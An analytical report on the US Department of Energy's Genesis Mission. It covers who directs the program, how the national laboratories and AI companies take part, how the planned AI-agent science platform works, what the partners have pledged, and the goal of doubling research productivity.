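# Leadership of the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's program of AI for science

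## What the Genesis Mission is and who directs it

The Genesis Mission is a US government effort to speed up scientific research by applying artificial intelligence to the Department of Energy's (DOE) data, supercomputers and laboratory instruments. President Donald Trump created it on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, directs the mission day to day. He works under Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who is responsible for the mission within the department. The president's science adviser has "general leadership" of the mission, which in practice means coordinating the other participating federal agencies.

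DOE has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run most of them on its behalf. The department's Office of Science, which funds basic research in the physical sciences, reports to Gil. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works on nonproliferation, has its own under secretary. At the launch, DOE said the workforce behind the mission was roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff.

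The order, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs DOE to join these resources into a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform. Foundation models and AI agents are central to the platform. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The order calls for scientific foundation models trained on federal research data. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, such as running code or operating an instrument. For example, a chemist might ask for a better battery material, and agents would propose candidates, simulate them and send the most promising to a robotic laboratory.

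The platform is supposed to help solve an official list of problems, the National Science and Technology Challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. DOE had 60 days to draft the list and 270 days to try to show a first working version of the platform on at least one of the problems. The order's preamble compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the order commits no funds. Its last section makes everything in it depend on money that Congress has appropriated.

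### Who has authority over what

Wright has the most direct authority, but only within DOE. Under section 2 of the order, he sets the mission's priorities as Secretary and ensures that the department's resources for it are brought together in a single secure platform. Section 3 also makes him responsible for building and operating that platform.

Wright delegated Gil's authority to him. The order allows the Secretary to designate "a senior political appointee" to oversee daily operations, but it names nobody and creates no post of director. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), a Department of Energy press release, announced that Wright had chosen Gil the same day and already called him "Genesis Mission Director". Under the order, Wright could replace him at any time.

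Under the U.S. Code's *Principal officers* (2023), Gil's permanent role as Under Secretary for Science is mostly to advise on gaps and duplication in the department's research, the condition of its multipurpose laboratories, grants, and long-term planning. The only stronger provision lets the Secretary assign extra duties in basic and applied research, including supervising research that other parts of the department carry out.

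Wright also cannot put Gil in charge of NNSA. Under the same statute, the head of NNSA answers to the Secretary, who may delegate that control only to the Deputy Secretary. This matters because the mission's stated goals include the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile, and because three of the laboratories with the most to offer the mission (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) belong to NNSA. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, welcomed the mission at its launch and promised that the agency would use AI in its work. But if Gil and Williams disagreed over, say, computer time at a weapons laboratory, Gil could not overrule Williams, and Wright or the Deputy Secretary would have to settle the dispute.

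The science adviser has a broader role that spans agencies, but it does not include control of any laboratory or supercomputer. When Trump signed the order, Michael Kratsios held the position, formally called Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, and also led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The adviser works through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body in which agencies coordinate their research, and issues guidance to keep the mission in line with national objectives. Section 5 also gives the adviser the tasks of convening agencies, coordinating fellowships and looking for international partners. The Secretary submits the annual report on the mission to the President through the adviser.

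The Department of Energy (DOE) puts more emphasis on its own role than Trump's order did. In its fact sheet for the first anniversary, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), DOE writes that it "leads" the mission "in coordination with" the adviser. The order had used "leadership" for the adviser and "implementing" for the Secretary. The new wording proves little, since a department can be expected to put itself first in its own fact sheet, but it fits the way the order divides the actual work.

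### Three decisions

DOE and the White House share control over the list of challenges. For the first list, DOE had to propose at least 20 problems. The adviser then had 30 days to review them and coordinate an expanded list with the other agencies, which could propose problems of their own. Each year after that, the Secretary reviews and updates the list "in consultation with" the adviser and the council. Section 4 gives nobody an explicit veto. Read literally, it would let Wright add a challenge over the adviser's objection, though doing so would bring him into conflict with the White House.

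DOE's offices had identified 26 challenges by early 2026, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). By November the department's list had grown to 33, with 20 federal agencies taking part. Congress has no role in adding problems to the list, but it does have a say in whether work on them is funded.

DOE mainly decides which companies to admit. The Secretary sets up arrangements for outside partners "in coordination with" the science adviser and a second White House official, the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The Secretary must also produce standard agreements, policies on who owns inventions, and procedures for vetting users. Coordination gives the two White House officials a say in the rules, but not a vote on individual companies. The order requires no new law because it relies on existing legal forms such as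 the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner share work. DOE named 24 companies as collaborators in December 2025, within weeks of the order.

None of the three officials has the authority to spend another agency's research money. Suppose Gil wanted the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, to put part of its grant budget into a fusion challenge. Gil and Wright could only ask. The adviser could also convene the agencies, plan resources with them, and start joint funding competitions, but the order allows each of these steps only as far as existing law and appropriations permit. Section 7 preserves the legal powers of each agency and its head, and the budget role of the White House Office of Management and Budget. NSF's leadership would therefore decide whether to contribute, within the purposes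 for which Congress had appropriated the money. Only Congress could provide new funds or lift a legal limit on existing funds.

The adviser still has some power, because an agency head whom the President appointed, and can usually dismiss, is unlikely to ignore a request from the President's own staff. Agencies have publicly supported the mission. NSF said it was "proud to join" in a statement by Brian Stone, its chief of staff, who was performing the duties of the director. NASA (2026) announced its support on July 22, 2026. These announcements show willingness, but they do not move money from one agency's budget to another's.

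Gil's office oversees a large research budget within DOE, but it cannot redirect NSF's money. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Zhang (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

### Gil's route to the post

Gil earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Stevens Institute of Technology in 1998 and then worked at IBM for more than two decades, according to Stevens News' *Stevens Alumnus Darío Gil '98 Confirmed as DOE Under Secretary of Science*. He also has a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT, according to his official Department of Energy biography, *Darío Gil*. At IBM he rose to senior vice president and director of research, and under his leadership the company put programmable quantum computers on the cloud for public use.

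According to his biography, Gil was also a driving force behind the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, in which companies, universities and government laboratories offered supercomputer time to researchers during the pandemic. DOE asks much the same of the mission's partners, on a far larger scale. He also chaired the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, and was its first chairman from industry in 30 years. He therefore came to DOE knowing both the companies it wants as partners in the mission and one of the agencies it wants to involve.

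Trump announced Gil's nomination in January 2025, and the Senate energy committee held its hearing on April 10. The Senate confirmed Gil on September 18, 2025, by 51 votes to 47 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Floor Activity*, 2025). The narrow margin is almost no evidence of what senators thought of Gil, because a single party-line vote covered nearly 50 nominees. *Senate Confirms Slate of Stalled Science Nominees* (McKenzie, 2025) explained that Republican leaders had just changed the rules so that the Senate could approve nominees in blocs. Williams of NNSA was confirmed in the same vote.

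Edwards (2026), in *Dario Gil, Conner Prochaska Confirmed for Top DOE Posts*, reported that the Senate had confirmed Gil "on Thursday", on a page dated March 2, 2026. The article must be describing the September vote, which was on a Thursday and included Prochaska. By March, Gil had already been directing the mission for three months. Most likely, the website put a new date on an old article.

Sources also differ on Gil's title. The correct title is "Under Secretary for Science", which appears in the Senate's record of the vote, the statute and DOE's biography. Axios' *Trump names IBM's Darío Gil for science post* (2025) called him under secretary "for science and innovation", and *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), an interview in *Scientific American*, still used that form in June 2026. The hearing record, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Griffith and Gil Nominations* (2026),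 uses a harmless variant, "Under Secretary of Energy for Science".

In the FedScoop interview, Gil said he tries to keep mission, team, infrastructure and budget in balance. He compared them to the legs of a table, which tilts if one fails and leaves the leader "always dealing with crisis". He sees his role as inspiring people more than giving them instructions, because he thinks nobody can micromanage an effort of national size. For example, he said DOE asks high-energy physicists to take seriously what AI means for their own field, rather than telling them that AI is the most important thing in the world. He called himself "responsible and accountable" for the mission's success.

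This management philosophy is fairly ordinary, as Gil half admitted ("they sound obvious and simple"). But he cannot give orders to NNSA or to other agencies and has to persuade them, so his light touch may be a matter of necessity as much as taste. He also has less control over some of the four legs than others. He can shape the team and help advance the infrastructure, but the President and Wright set the mission, and the budget depends on Congress. In the same interview, he declined to say how much the mission would cost.

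### The laboratory team

A team drawn entirely from the national laboratories does the technical work. Grisham (2026) listed its members as of May 2026 in *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, a set of slides for a DOE data meeting. Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was technical director, and Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory was deputy. A small operations staff supported them, and five teams did the development work.

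| Team | Task | Leads, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Develops AI models and agents, combining commercial systems with DOE's expertise | Court Corley (Pacific Northwest), Earl Lawrence (Los Alamos) |
| Infrastructure | Provides and secures the computers, cloud services and software | Sarp Oral (Oak Ridge), Siva Rajamanickam (Sandia) |
| Data | Prepares results from experiments and simulations for use by AI | Dana Grisham (Sandia), Ana Kupresanin (Lawrence Berkeley) |
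| Partnerships | Arranges work with companies, universities and other agencies | Mike Lang (Los Alamos), Daniel Ratner (SLAC) |
| National challenges | Works with the projects that apply the platform to the challenges | Kevin Dixon (Sandia), Don Haynes (Los Alamos), Shantenu Jha (Princeton Plasma Physics), Chris Ritter (Idaho) |

The first three teams build the platform together. When a scientist types a question, agents from the models team form a hypothesis, set up a simulation, design an experiment and analyze the results. They run on machines that the infrastructure team has connected, both in the laboratories and in commercial clouds. The data team supplies earlier results to the agents and hopes to store the agents' reasoning for later use. The national challenges team brings in real problems, and the partnerships team finds outsiders who can contribute.

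The data team's plans show that little of the mission runs by command. The team is designing a "federated" system, in which each laboratory or scientific field controls its own data, including who may see it, and agrees to common standards for describing it. Six months after the order, Grisham listed data-use agreements among the major problems still to solve. The team still needed them with universities and companies, and among DOE's own laboratories, production plants and other sites.

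The director, Gil, is a political appointee, but the leads come from the laboratories, where most staff are not federal officials. Grisham, for example, works for the Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia under contract. Such staff know the machines and the data, and they can keep their jobs when an administration leaves, whereas Gil probably won't. But they cannot commit the government to anything, so Gil or Wright has to decide whether to admit a company or change the list of challenges. Both men answer to the President and, when called to testify, to Congress.

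The laboratories that help run the mission also compete for its awards. Idaho National Laboratory supplies one of the four leads for national challenges, and it also heads Prometheus, a nuclear energy project with 32 partners that DOE selected for the mission. This overlap is a reason to want a transparent selection process, though it is not evidence of favoritism, since DOE makes the awards.

The choice of laboratories looks deliberate too. Spears comes from Livermore, and each of the five teams has at least one lead from Los Alamos or Sandia. All three are NNSA laboratories, and they account for nine of the 17 people on the May list, counting the operations staff. Gil cannot command NNSA, but people from its laboratories hold senior positions throughout the technical team, which may well be a more effective way to get its cooperation than giving it orders.

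### Who holds the posts in late 2026

Gil was still Under Secretary and leading the mission when Zhang published the interview on November 20, 2026. The latest clear evidence for Wright is from September 25, when he appeared as Energy Secretary in Heatmap News' *Transcript* (2026). He had also announced the mission's first selected projects in July, in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The evidence for Kratsios and Spears is weaker. The department's anniversary fact sheet mentions the science adviser without giving a name, so it does not show whether Kratsios still holds the post in December. The evidence for Spears's position is the list from May.

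It is unclear who, if anyone, is now the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. The investor David Sacks had the role when Trump signed the order, but the White House staff for AI has changed a great deal since. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan, a senior adviser who had shaped the administration's AI plan, would leave at the end of June. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* later described Susie Wiles, by then the former chief of staff, as the person who had held AI policy together for eight months. A vacancy would affect the mission mainly because the order requires DOE to coordinate its rules for outside partners with both the Special Advisor and the science adviser, and only the science adviser would be left.

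## The laboratories, the companies and the platform they are building

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) lists 66 organizations on its partner page, from Nvidia to the Tennessee Valley Authority, but does not sort them by what they have agreed to do. The word "partner" covers four kinds of relationship, and one organization can have several. Nvidia, for example, has signed an agreement with DOE, pledged resources to the mission and supplied chips for its supercomputers.

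| Relationship | What the partner gives | What it gets | What binds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | Scientists, data, computers and instruments | DOE funding | Usually an operating contract with DOE |
| Company with a signed agreement | A stated intention to work together | Recognition, and a route to joint projects | Very little until it signs something further |
| Consortium member | Computing, AI tools, expertise, sometimes money | Contacts, working groups, help in finding teams to bid with | Its own pledge |
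| Supercomputer supplier | Hardware, and in some cases investment | Payment, or use of the machine | The agreement for that machine |

The laboratories carry most of the load. FedScoop reported that they and the Office of Science do most of the day-to-day work.

The second relationship is the loosest. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), released that December, names most of the best-known companies in American AI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI develop leading AI models. AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and Nvidia design chips, while Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing. IBM, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Palantir also signed, as did Project Prometheus, an AI company distinct from the Idaho-led nuclear project of the same name.

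The 24 companies signed memorandums of understanding, which record what two sides hope to do together and normally oblige neither to pay or deliver anything. DOE said the signatories had either answered one of its requests for information or already had projects with the department or its laboratories. It attached one condition, that products made for the mission be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should not depend on one company's hardware.

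Of the 24, only Anthropic is missing from DOE's current partner page, which is undated. It has probably not left. It announced a multi-year partnership with DOE covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and was among the companies that pledged resources in October 2026.

DOE set up the third relationship, the Genesis Mission Consortium, in February 2026. The consortium matches members with one another, publicizes funding calls and runs working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, according to DOE's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). TechWerx, an intermediary that the nonprofit RTI International operates for DOE, administers it. By July the consortium included all 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. In November,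 Gil put the number of participating organizations at around 70.

### How the platform is meant to work

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the American Science and Security Platform as a single "SI-driven discovery system". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which DOE now uses to mean artificial intelligence in general, without implying that it surpasses humans. The platform is a common point of access to equipment that DOE mostly owns already, with AI agents to operate it.

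Suppose a university chemist wants a strong magnet that contains no rare-earth metals. In the finished system, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The chemist signs in with a university account, which DOE accepts as proof of identity.
2. The chemist picks an AI model from a menu and receives a digital key for it, without having to arrange a purchase.
3. An agent searches the laboratories' data catalogs for earlier measurements of similar materials, and retrieves those the chemist has permission to use.
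4. The agent proposes a hypothesis, for instance that a certain compound of iron and nitrogen will stay magnetic when hot.
5. Agents set up a simulation of the compound and its close relatives, run it on a supercomputer and discard the candidates that fail.
6. An automated laboratory makes samples of the remaining candidates and measures them.
7. The agent compares the measurements with its prediction, revises the hypothesis and starts again.

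The hoped-for gain is in the last step, because agents could go through the whole loop overnight. Scientists already do the other steps, but a person has to carry the results from one to the next, often after waiting for a colleague, a computer or an instrument.

A materials project at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado is an example of part of the loop in practice. *Accelerating the frontiers of scientific discovery* (Kohli and Narain, 2026) quotes Steven Spurgeon, a materials scientist there who put Google's Gemini model in charge of adjusting microscopes. Calibration used to take more than 90 minutes and now takes about 13. Focusing an image used to take as many as 50 manual steps and now takes two. Spurgeon says the laboratory can now run experiments in which the system observes, reasons and decides as it goes, and that this has opened up materials his team could not have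 explored by hand.

Those time savings are useful, but Kohli and Narain are Google executives writing about a Google product, and the figures measure how quickly an instrument was set up, not how many good materials resulted. They also work out to a speedup of about seven times, not the eight that Spurgeon claims. Gil told Congress in December 2025 that DOE already had some workflows in which supercomputers conduct experiments and iterate on the results without a person in between. The platform would add a way for scientists elsewhere to use them.

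### Why the data stays where it is

Under the data team's federated design, DOE's data stays in separate stores, and the platform finds it through common catalogs. A catalog entry might list what an experiment measured, the units and format of the data, and who may see the results. An agent can use the entry to find the data without holding a copy.

The laboratories have good reasons to keep their data where it is. The largest facilities produce so much that moving all of it would be slow and expensive. The people who ran an experiment also know about problems in its data, such as a detector that was faulty for a week. An AI model trained on the raw numbers would learn the fault along with the physics. Some of the data is also legally restricted because it is classified, falls under export controls, or belongs to companies that paid for the experiment. A laboratory that hands over a copy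 loses much of its ability to enforce these restrictions.

Building the platform requires a great deal of negotiation and data cleaning. Gil told Congress that the mission would have to prepare data "discipline by discipline and field by field". Almost a year later, he was still describing a "huge amount of effort" needed to make existing datasets ready for AI (Wilkinson (2026), *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Preparing data may well be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because an AI agent that can submit a simulation in seconds still cannot do much with 20 years of unlabeled measurements.

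### Whether DOE met the August deadline

The order set a target of August 21, 2026, 270 days after it was signed, for demonstrating the platform's "initial operating capability" on at least one challenge. Earlier that year, Gil promised a "minimum viable product" by year's end, and FedScoop reported that the format of the demonstration was still undecided.

DOE showed the platform on July 22, a month before the deadline, at a summit in Washington. Spears, the technical director, told the audience, "We have a platform with a capital 'P' here today." The demonstration was a prerecorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video covered the Model Access Gateway (the menu of AI models in step 2 above), simulation agents, laboratory datasets and tools that DOE has built for AI models to use. Researchers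 can also connect their own tools.

Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory said the single sign-on was the problem her colleagues had most wanted to solve. It is probably a bigger achievement than it sounds. Tourassi called it an administrative challenge as well as a technical one, since laboratories and companies with separate security rules all had to accept one another's users.

DOE unveiled a first version of the platform in time, but it is much less clear that it demonstrated an initial operating capability in the order's sense. FedScoop's report does not use that term or name a challenge that the platform was shown working on. The features it describes provide access to models, data and computers, whereas the order called for the platform to be demonstrated on a problem. The same day, DOE announced 278 research teams whose projects do address the challenges, but it only promised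 them access to the platform. The order only required the Secretary to "seek to" meet the target, so a shortfall would not have broken it. Without a named challenge and a result that outsiders could inspect, the fairest conclusion is that DOE has not shown that it met the order's requirement for a demonstration.

### The first awards

DOE's first large awards under the mission's name came in December 2025, within three weeks of the order. They totaled $320 million and went largely to the national laboratories, as Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported. Two of them pay for central parts of the platform:

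- **The American Science Cloud** received $40 million, shared among four laboratories. It will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers more widely.
- **The Transformational AI Models Consortium**, led by Argonne National Laboratory, received $30 million to build AI models that improve themselves as they work on scientific and engineering problems. It is separate from the Genesis Mission Consortium that companies join.

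The other awards included research that combines computing with high-energy physics, nuclear science and related fields. Zhang noted that DOE had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so the mission began partly as a new name for work already in progress. That is a sensible way to start quickly, but it makes the $320 million a poor measure of how much new work the order prompted.

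### Lux and the larger machines

The mission's first new supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and runs on AMD's Instinct MI355X processors. In its anniversary fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) counts bringing Lux online "in less than a year" as a major milestone. DOE and AMD had announced the machine in October 2025, before the order, with a target date of early 2026. Discovery, a larger Oak Ridge machine with AMD chips, is due in 2028.

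Nvidia and Oracle are building the biggest machine, Solstice, at Argonne, near Chicago. They plan to install 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors in it and 10,000 in a smaller system next to it, called Equinox. Nvidia quoted Argonne's director as saying the new system would connect directly to experimental facilities such as the laboratory's X-ray source. The platform needs this kind of link between steps 5 and 6. At Los Alamos, a machine named Mission will run classified applications for NNSA. Nvidia expects it to be operational in late 2027.

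*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a set of slides from May, put DOE's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops on about 230 megawatts of power. A zettaflop is a thousand billion billion calculations a second. The figure is for low-precision calculations, which keep only a few digits of each number. These suit AI models well, but many traditional physics simulations need more digits and run far more slowly on the same chips. The total also very likely includes unfinished machines, because Nvidia rated Solstice and Equinox together at 2.2 zettaflops, more than half the total, and Solstice was still to come.

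### What the $2.5 billion consists of

According to the anniversary fact sheet, the mission has "secured $2.5 billion in SI tools and computing resources" from consortium partners. The figure is a sum of pledges, mostly of things other than money, and the giver set the value of at least the largest one.

On July 22, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) gave a first total of more than $800 million in "reported commitments by consortium members", which included computing credits, access to models, staff expertise and "direct funding". On October 8, the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 companies, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026),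 which also named Amazon Web Services and Micron. The five largest pledges total $2 billion, leaving $400 million among the other six companies.

The July and October totals add up to $3.2 billion, more than the $2.5 billion that DOE claimed in November. Either both totals include some of the same pledges, or DOE has dropped some. Google's $150 million, for example, may include the $40 million it promised in July.

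Nvidia's pledge, which is two-fifths of the whole, is the hardest to define precisely. It runs for five years, and Nvidia values it at $1 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). It will support university research, fund quantum computing in the United States and back cloud providers that serve the government. Nvidia has not explained how it will divide the money among the three. Only some of that looks like computing that mission scientists could use, and the support for cloud providers may also go to Nvidia's own customers.

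Google has been more specific. Its July pledge consisted of cloud credits and "tokens", the units in which AI companies measure the use of their models. It also offered the mission's research teams its scientific AI tools in kind, and gave tens of thousands of laboratory staff, including managers, the option of using Gemini for a year.

DOE has not published a breakdown of the $2.5 billion into cash, credits and discounts, so the cash share is unknown. The value of the non-cash part depends on whether it is measured by the company's list price, the company's cost or what the laboratories would otherwise have spent. For example, a company might pledge $100 million of model use at list price and spend $40 million providing it. The laboratories gain the full $100 million only if they would otherwise have bought that much at that price. If they would have negotiated a discount or used half as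 much, the gift is worth less to them.

The credits also depend on spare computing capacity. 凤凰网's *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that the big cloud companies were already short of capacity and that it was unclear how they would reserve any for researchers. Even so, a research group that could never have afforded a leading AI model may now get one free. The $2.5 billion is a different kind of money from federal spending, so the two should not be added together.

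### A faster kind of partnership, and its terms

Wright's main argument for working this way is speed. When DOE announced the Argonne machines in October 2025, he argued that winning the AI race would take new and creative partnerships. Buying a leading supercomputer the conventional way takes DOE several years, and by then its chips are no longer the best available. Under the new model, companies provide some of the capital and share the use of the machine. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reported that Solstice would involve "industry investments and use cases". Lux is the best evidence for Wright's argument, since DOE had it running within a year.

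*Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) quotes Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, as saying that firms invest first and "then the revenue will flow". He called the approach refreshing and said it was less about money than about building something together. Companies can have both motives, but one that contributes in the hope of later sales will expect some advantage when DOE starts buying. A year of free Gemini for tens of thousands of staff is generous, and such offers are also a long-established way to win customers.

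The critics' first complaint was vagueness. Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission* observed that the order set deadlines for assessments and the first working version but specified no budget or measurable scientific results. The memorandums added little detail because they left the real commitments to later agreements.

Ownership is a harder problem. Suppose a company's AI model proposes an alloy, a laboratory's robots make it, and the idea rests on decades of federally funded measurements. US patent law recognizes only human inventors, so the parties would first have to establish which person, if any, contributed enough to count as an inventor. DOE can start from its cooperative research and development agreements, in which the partners settle rights in advance and the government normally keeps a license to use what its laboratories help invent. The order also requires ownership policies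 that explicitly cover discoveries from experiments directed by AI. The administration therefore anticipated the problem, but whether it has solved it depends on the terms of individual agreements.

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, described the order in *White House Orders AI for Science* as a plan to share US data and resources with top AI companies. Gil told Congress that good scientific data would take AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering, and called data "the heart of the equation". If he is right, access to the laboratories' unpublished results could be worth more to an AI company than the credits it gives away.

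DOE protects laboratory data mainly through the platform's design, which lets a laboratory use a company's model to answer questions about a dataset without handing the dataset over. The order adds vetting and security rules for outside users. These measures should work reasonably well against wholesale copying, but less well against a company using thousands of scientists' questions and corrections to make its next model better at chemistry. Only the contracts can prevent that, because they determine whether a company may train on what passes through its model. For a public program, those terms deserve at least as much attention as the size of the pledges.

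## The goal of doubling research productivity and the money behind it

DOE wants the Genesis Mission to make US research twice as productive within ten years, and to double its impact as well. This target does not appear in Trump's order. Gil applies the goal to the whole country. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he spoke of doubling what the nation gets from its "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Companies do most of that research, while DOE's Office of Science has a budget of about $8 billion a year.

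Officials have stated the goal in ways that differ in meaning. Productivity here means the amount of useful research the country gets for each dollar. In *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the White House instead speaks of doubling "America's R&D output". A country could double its output by spending twice as much, with no gain in productivity. It could also raise productivity without producing more research. If spending fell by 13% and output stayed the same, productivity would rise by 15%.

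Wright gave the clearest definition of the doubling in June, when a Republican congressman asked him how DOE would measure it. He suggested getting "the equivalent of $2 trillion a year of research advancement" for $1 trillion, according to *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* (Zhang, 2026). Doubling in ten years takes growth of about 7.2% a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would buy as much research after five years as $1.41 trillion buys today. If productivity did not improve in the first three years, it would have to grow by 10.4% a year in the remaining seven.

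DOE cannot reach this goal through its own research. If the mission doubled the productivity of every dollar that the Office of Science spends, the gain would be worth about $8 billion a year, less than 1% of what the goal requires. The rest would have to come from companies, universities and other agencies that adopt the mission's tools and methods. DOE's work has spread this way before. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, which Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning model of protein shapes. But reliance on outsiders makes it hard to tell who deserves the credit. Drug companies are already buying commercial AI, and if they became twice as productive, the mission could appear to have succeeded without having contributed much.

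### How anyone would know

Zhang reported that in December 2025, Gil gave Congress four ways to judge the mission: how much computing power it has for AI, how much data it has prepared for AI, how well its models solve problems, and whether researchers adopt them. None of these measures could show on its own that research productivity had doubled.

Computing capacity and data are inputs. The Solstice and Equinox supercomputers should roughly double DOE's AI computing when they start up, even if they haven't yet contributed to any research. Adoption is necessary but is weak evidence of higher productivity, since people also adopt tools that waste their time. Problem-solving comes closest to measuring research productivity, provided that the problems are real research problems and somebody knows what it took to solve them before. Even then, a laboratory could improve on all four measures without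 producing more results. For example, its agents might propose twice as many promising alloys while its furnaces could make only as many samples as before.

Measures of scientific output also have problems. AI makes it easy to write more papers, so counting papers would overstate the mission's progress. Wright suggested measuring the speed of drug discovery, which matters more to the public, but a drug often takes more than ten years to reach patients, so many of the drugs that researchers start on now will not arrive until after the deadline.

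A better approach is to measure the time and cost of particular tasks before and after scientists start using the new tools. Some of the mission's official challenges already have targets of this kind, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP. The nuclear energy challenge aims to at least halve the time it takes to deliver a plant and to cut operating costs by more than 50%. Another challenge aims to halve the time that staff at hazardous nuclear sites spend on planning and documentation. An outsider could check these figures, although they would not add up to a national total.

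A doubling also needs a starting point, and DOE does not appear to have published one. Without it, nobody could show whether research productivity had doubled. The trillion dollars can't serve as the baseline because it measures spending, not what the spending achieves. DOE's anniversary fact sheet repeats the goal without giving a starting level or a start date. Gil has offered more concrete milestones, which Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed as quantum computers that aren't error-prone by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. People will be able to tell whether these milestones are met, but meeting them would not show that American research had become twice as productive.

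### How the list of challenges grew to 33

DOE published its first list of challenges in February 2026 (AIP, *The Week of Feb. 16, 2026*, 2026). The order had named six fields, and DOE's 26 challenges largely came from projects that the national laboratories were already running. The challenge on the electric grid, for instance, builds on simulation work at the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Drawing on existing work was a sensible way to meet a 60-day deadline, but it means the list reflects what the laboratories were already good at, perhaps more than what the country most needs.

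IFP argued that 26 was too many, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. It recommended that DOE choose a handful of priorities, each with a result that the department could measure and explain to Congress. IFP also recognized that DOE might resist because some laboratories would gain more than others and members of Congress might turn against a mission that did nothing for their states.

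Instead, the list grew on July 22, 2026, when the White House described 18 challenges that would involve agencies across the government. Seven have the same or nearly the same names as challenges on DOE's original list, such as autonomous laboratories and microelectronics. Three look like broader versions of old ones. The other eight appear to be new, and most concern health or biology. In one, the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine health records and genetic data with DOE's supercomputers to detect disease earlier. In another, NASA and DOE will search more than 150 petabytes of space data for discoveries that earlier researchers missed.

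Eight additions to the original 26 would give the current total of 33 if DOE had merged or dropped one of the originals. That is a guess, because the White House did not match the new list to the old one. The longer list suits a goal that covers all of American research, of which medicine is a large part, but it also spreads the mission's money and attention more thinly.

### The $293 million call

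DOE opened its main competition for research teams on March 17, 2026, offering $293 million for work on 21 topics. It also called these topics challenges, but they only partly matched the 26 challenges on its list. DOE offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, enough to try out an idea, and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years.

The terms were unusual. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, wrote that proposals essentially had to include an industry partner. The partner also had to make a binding commitment, whereas a non-binding letter of support used to be enough. DOE advertised for people to review the proposals, which Lockwood thinks was because the call for proposals was so broad that most of the usual reviewers were submitting their own.

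DOE received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, which it describes as twice the response to any comparable opportunity it had offered. Phase I applications and Phase II letters of intent were both due six weeks after March 17, so the total probably includes many short letters as well as full proposals. Interest was still clearly high, but researchers whose usual funding was under threat also had good reason to apply, so the total does not measure enthusiasm for AI alone.

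In July, Wright announced the first 278 selections. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Although companies lead few projects, they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The Department of Energy said that selection did not commit it to funding a project, because it still had to negotiate each award.

On October 8, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards and six more Phase I projects in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Together with the projects announced in July, that makes 296, but DOE counts 297. It may have added a project between the two announcements or corrected the July figure. By either count, it chose fewer than 6% of the submissions.

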